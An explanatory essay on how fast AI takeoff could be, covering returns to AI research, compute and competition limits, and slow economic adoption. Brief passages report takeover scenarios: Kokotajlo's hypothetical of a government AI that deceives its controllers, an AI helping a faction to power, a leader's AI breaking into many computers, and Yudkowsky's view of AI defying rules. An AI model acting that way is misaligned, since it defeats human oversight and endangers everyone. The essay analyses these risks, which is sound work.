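The most prominent recent review is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The review relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three fields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends well below 1.

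Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They start with software that takes 4.5 months to double in quality, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings the pace is more than ten times higher:

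4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

This result depends not only on r but also on how much a larger research workforce speeds up progress. In the averages that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. That is surprising, because people in a larger workforce usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, their method would give about 23 months if doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, and about 44 months if it raised the pace by 41%. So people who agree that progress will accelerate can still disagree a great deal about how soon it will matter.

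The historical estimates may also be too high. Compute grew very quickly over the period they cover, and some methods, such as the transformer, help much more when compute is plentiful, so part of what looks like better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to using a single number at all. Doing so implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, and therefore that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

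Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, vast numbers of AI systems doing research are held up until people finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1 for both.

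Tadepalli's central estimates, published in late October 2026, are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two, and its range covers very different futures:

| Estimate | r | Each doubling of total research, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's efficiency return, bottom of the 95% interval | 0.45 | 46% longer |
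| Tadepalli's efficiency return, central value | 1.07 | 5% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest central value | 1.2 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest central value | 1.9 | 46% shorter |
| Tadepalli's efficiency return, top of the 95% interval | 2.52 | 65% shorter |

The 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated permanently, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

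Self-sustaining acceleration can also be slow enough to be consistent with gradual progress. If r is 1.07, total research would have to grow a thousandfold for the growth rate of AI technology to rise by about 60%.

### Experiments need chips and time

The argument so far assumes that more AI researchers means more research, but they need chips to test their ideas. If a company has enough chips for only 100 large experiments a week, a million AI researchers might choose better experiments than a hundred people would, but they couldn't run more of them.

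The central question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is how easily thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. If it can't, useful research effort is limited, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if human researchers could have made it explode without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

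They tried to measure how well one substitutes for the other, but the results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues point out that much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software doesn't solve this, because it also lets companies train larger models, which then require larger experiments. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might help them do this better.

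Experiments also take time. A large training run can last three months or more, so a company that waits for each run to finish before starting the next gets at most four new models a year, even if its researchers think a thousand times faster than people. It can partly get around this by improving an existing model or making training more efficient, but nobody has direct evidence of how much that would help.

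The limit is stricter when research needs physical experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that test one hypothesis at a time. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Better judgement reduced the number of tests but not the length of each one. Luuk accepts that this constraint is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The constraint matters more for what AI could do afterwards in medicine or manufacturing.

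The loop may also run for a while and then stall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. From then on, progress depends on the other process.

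Tadepalli's model doesn't include the chips needed for experiments or training, so if those turn out to be the tightest limit, the chance of an explosion is lower than 49%.

### What competition does to the pace

None of these limits depends on how many developers there are. Competition could still change the pace, and it does so in both directions.

Competing laboratories divide the world's chips among themselves and use some of them to make the same discoveries. Suppose three laboratories each find 100 improvements a year, and 40 of these are the same in all three. If nobody shares anything, each laboratory has 100 improvements to build on. If everything spreads, each has the 40 common ones plus the other 60 from each of the three, 220 in total. That is more than twice what a laboratory would have alone, but fewer than the 300 they could have found if they had agreed to search in different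 places.

Competition also discourages restraint, because a laboratory that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models this pressure during a takeoff that runs from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. If it spends more, it finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. With three laboratories, each gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes account of only a third of that risk.

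| Arrangement in Gan's model | Share of compute spent on research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months |
| A common rule that may delay takeoff by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months |
| Three laboratories with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
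| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months |

Nearly all the model's inputs are assumptions. The 18-month race and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them as judgements in a worked example. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months, and then adjusted the incentive to win until three racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model therefore assumes that a race takes 18 months, and estimates only how much longer takeoff would be if laboratories coordinated.

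The 69-month figure is hard to take literally. It requires laboratories to spend almost nothing on research for more than five years, and that choice is best only because the calculation ignores what customers would gain from better AI. A shared rule with a limited delay is easier to imagine, and it still makes takeoff a year longer than it would be in a race.

Each laboratory in the model has its own chips, so adding a competitor adds to the industry's total supply. Comparing two, three and four laboratories therefore doesn't show how much dividing a fixed supply of chips slows progress. Gan's equations imply that if the three racing laboratories merged and kept spending half their compute on research, they would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18.

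Whether close competition slows AI progress depends on what would replace it. Competition slows takeoff by about five and a half months compared with a merged project going at full speed, but speeds it up by at least 12 months compared with a common rule. A single project whose leaders felt safe from rivals might move faster or slower than competing projects would.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by working faster. But Gan assumes that pooling ideas doesn't speed up research, so this result is only about motives. In practice, publication takes time and companies keep some work private, so they still have a reason to race.

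Gan also considers the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. Requiring more safety work could shorten takeoff. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 75% and finish in about 16 months. The risk of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%, because the extra safety research would reduce the risk more than the extra speed would raise it. A single laboratory that holds back achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

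### Three months behind and only halfway there

Forecasters modelled takeoff before they had much data about it. The three years in Davidson's 2023 model start when AI can do only 20% of human work. The AI Futures Project's 18 months start later, once AI has automated software engineering, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains how to turn those 18 months into a path for AI ability, which runs from 0% at the start of takeoff to 100% at the end. Research speeds up as chips accumulate. Better AI also makes research more productive, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end as at the start. Together, these two effects make progress about 28 times faster in the final days than in the first ones.

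As a result, the leader is only about halfway at month 15 and covers the rest in three months. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path three months later:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Rival's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 4% |
| 9 | 18% | 10% |
| 12 | 29% | 18% |
| 15 | 49% | 29% |
| 18 | 100% | 49% |

The near peer stays three months behind the leader throughout, but the capability gap grows from 4 points to 51, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. When the leader has AI that surpasses every human scientist, the near peer is only halfway there. A follower six months behind, roughly where the best Chinese models are now, would be 29% of the way there.

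The rival still finishes three months later, so the race is close in time, and step 3 of the gradualist argument fully holds. Premise 4 is much less certain, because the leader has three months to use abilities that nobody else has. Three months might be too short to build factories or weapons, but it could be long enough to break into a very large number of computers.

The percentages measure position on Gan's scale, not how much an AI at that point could do. An AI at 49% can already do all the engineering behind AI research, and might be nearly as useful as the leader's AI for many purposes. The shape of the path also depends on the assumptions behind it. If better AI didn't make research more productive, a takeoff that began at the same pace would last about 30 months and speed up much less towards the end.

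A longer takeoff doesn't necessarily help the rival. If the path takes 36 months and the other assumptions stay the same, the second half of the progress still takes only about four months. A rival three months behind would be at 58% when the leader finished. Most of the extra time comes early, when the gap is small.

### What 2026 has shown so far

AI's role in AI research has grown very quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people used chatbots to write short pieces of code until 2025, and have since used agents that write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work under only loose human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

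These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their progress. A researcher who spends $600 a day may be getting several times as much done, or may be running many agents on ideas that don't work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index and takes roughly three times as much research. For the feedback loop between AI abilities and research to sustain itself, a seven-point improvement therefore has to triple the amount of research a company gets done, which is about 15% more research for every point.

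The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, productivity should have risen roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or between 2% and 4% a point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

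The calculation is very rough, and it averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point on the index may already be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

Other evidence from 2026 also shows that the use of AI in research has grown much more than progress has accelerated. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks in September as flat. Epoch's index has risen at about the same rate since 2024, although companies now have far more chips and far more help from AI.

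One explanation is that AI has been doing the easier parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

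Chan and colleagues are more alarmed. They agree that AI doesn't yet help enough to cause an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably close to that level. Extending recent trends, they suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. They admit that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Some of the paper's co-authors work for the companies trying to automate this research, so they know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in how important it seems.

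Forecasters were more cautious in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better software, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. Those forecasts came before most of the rise in AI's share of research work, and nobody has repeated the study with the newest models.

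The evidence supports premise 5 for now, but the reason is that the loop has been too weak to sustain itself at any company, not that companies are competing. If AI gets better at the harder parts of research, the loop could strengthen at all the leading companies within months of each other. If progress doubled in speed, Epoch's index would rise by about 28 points a year instead of 14, though outsiders would see this only once companies released the models.

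## How quickly the economy takes AI up

Even if the pace of AI research doubled, economic growth might barely change for years, because a firm that buys a better model still has to find uses for it, check its output and change how its staff work. Many people who expect a gradual transition are relying on this delay, which could occur even if premise 5 is false and AI abilities grow explosively.

### What happened when factories bought electric motors

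In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were running, a breakdown could stop the whole factory, and the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts.

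American factories began using electric motors around 1883. The first systems replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

The bigger gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and shut down one department without stopping the rest. Factories could also be light single-storey buildings, because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. But a firm usually needed a new factory to get all these benefits, and its old one still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think this largely explains why electrification was so slow before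 the 1920s. Electricity also stayed expensive until the First World War.

According to David (1990), electricity drove about 5% of factory machinery around 1900, some twenty years after Edison's first generating stations. The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth took even longer to pick up. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

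David and Wright credit other causes as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so firms had a new reason to get more from each worker. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new buildings.

Electrification is good evidence that a technology can spread for decades before it raises productivity much. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take, because an office doesn't need a new building to use a language model. The delay also ended with a surge in productivity growth in the 1920s, which a forecaster extending the trend from the previous thirty years would have badly underestimated.

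### "AI as normal technology"

The fullest case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They aren't claiming that AI will matter little, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

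Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. A better model directly speeds up only the invention of methods. Product development and adoption have their own limits, so the argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve.

Adoption of AI is slower where mistakes can do serious harm and are hard to foresee. The American health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that doctors can be sued for malpractice, which gives them a strong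 reason to check what a chatbot tells them. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors said they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Regulation also slows adoption. Medical devices need official approval, and American air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods.

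Some products can also improve only through use. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because a car can't learn by crashing a million times. And much of what an organization knows is in its employees' heads, so each organization may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

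AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay, but the gap between their forecasts is too unstable to use as an estimate of how long adoption takes. Their 2023 forecasts put the full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for full automation had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, and that different wordings of the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

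The main weakness in the argument for slow adoption is that AI might help with adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AI that does nearly all intellectual work could rewrite a firm's procedures, interview its staff about what they know and prepare the evidence a regulator wants. But it couldn't make a five-year medical trial finish in a month or force a regulator to approve the result. How much of the delay would remain depends on how much of it comes from office work rather than from waiting for other people or physical processes.

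Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving an AI's design would not remove the limits outside it, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their essay leaves out military AI, where secrecy and competition between states may change the incentives.

### What firms report, and what they pay

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The question was the same both times, so its wording can't explain the rise. If the share kept growing at this rate, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. But the question doesn't measure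 how much firms use AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a whole department.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and profit is an imperfect measure of benefit because if every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

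Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software, where adoption has few legal barriers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Early electric factories similarly had a better source of power but kept the rest of the process. Some of the extra code may improve existing products in ways that a count of releases misses.

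AI companies' sales suggest much faster uptake. Few companies of their size have ever grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters.

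User numbers make AI adoption look faster and deeper than it is. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that it had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

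Those figures are one to two years old, and the growth in revenue suggests that people use AI much more heavily today. A firm can try a chatbot out of curiosity, but it is unlikely to keep spending more on one that isn't useful. Still, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output, so it can triple without noticeably changing the growth of the world economy. Revenue understates AI's effect, though, because customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for.

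### How a slow takeoff could still feel sudden

Christiano's test calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose that people always produce 1 unit a year and that AI can do the same work without them. If AI's output triples every year, the economy grows like this:

| Years before or after AI matches human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
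|---|---|---|---|
| 4 before | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 3 before | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 before | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 1 before | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| AI matches human output | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 after | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, the total almost doubled, from 1.01 to 2. If human output also grew by 3% a year, the total would more than double over those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow.

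But the change might not feel gradual to people living through it. Three years before AI matched human output, it would be adding about 2 percentage points to annual growth, which a government could mistake for a good year. Four years later, the economy would be doubling annually, and AI would be producing three times as much as everyone else combined. A leader elected in an ordinary economy could see this happen within one term.

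The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only half as much as people do. By then, total output has risen only 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, which is close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, though revenue is only a rough guide to what AI produces.

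The example also assumes that total output is the sum of what AI and people would produce separately. But a programmer and an AI may produce more together than they would separately. AI would then raise output earlier, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. This effect will be small if AI works best without people. Christiano has since raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from about 30% to between 40% and 50%, but he expects most of those cases to be close to the boundary between fast and slow.

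### Whether output is worth watching

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff even when the arithmetic is right. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could come years before or after growth speeds up.

He gives several reasons why it might come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still guide a political faction to power. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which might take longer than a political or military takeover. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, as in a cold war, so that it never reaches the market. Or research might move so quickly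 that by the time one generation of AI had raised growth, developers would already have built several more powerful generations.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that the balance of power can change enormously without growth speeding up, but the conquests took about two centuries, so it doesn't show that such a change can happen quickly.

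He also describes two futures that he thinks Christiano's test would misclassify. In one, firms take years to adopt AI, but weaker systems are already very profitable, many developers are close together and the public is alarmed. When the delayed products arrive, along with much more advanced AI, growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This counts as fast under the test, even though everyone had plenty of warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon deceives the people meant to control it, but for years it is too expensive to transform the economy, so this counts as slow.

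Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return, such as whether people get to learn from smaller failures first and whether many projects share the progress. So a takeoff's slowness would depend partly on how widely progress was shared. His definition also has no exact threshold, so forecasters would struggle to agree on whether a takeoff had met it.

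Christiano disagreed, telling Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so firms could use them to speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions exist. The rise in AI companies' revenue fits this, but the surveys of other firms don't yet. Growth could even dip at first. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, cited economic research that found firms' costs of adjusting to a major new technology can temporarily reduce output.

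Yudkowsky takes the most extreme position. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would hold back useful AI until some AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

So far, growth has been ordinary. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly. He pointed to average US growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

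This evidence doesn't help us choose between Yudkowsky's view and the "normal technology" view, because both predict ordinary growth for now. It is more of a problem for Christiano, who expects AI to raise growth well above normal before it is far beyond human ability. A few more years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against his view if AI had reached human level, but only weak evidence if AI were still well short of it.

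### Whether slow adoption holds back the leader

Slow adoption does little to hold back a developer that uses AI for its own research. It has no customers to persuade, usually needs no regulator's approval, and has staff who already understand the technology and work mostly on computers. It is like a 1920s firm that could build its factory around electric motors from the start. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did under loose supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, while the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

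The barriers matter when the leader wants to use its AI outside the company, for example to test and manufacture a drug or a weapon. But they are weakest for software, including cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. A hospital or power company that wants to defend itself with AI has to buy it, test it and train its staff. In a cyber conflict, slow adoption could therefore increase the leader's advantage.

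Slow adoption could also leave AI companies with less money for chips. They pay for chips with sales and investment, and investors may lose patience if most customers still see no effect on their profits. At present, a shortage of money isn't slowing the leaders much. Anthropic's revenue is more than $65 billion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it spends roughly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure.
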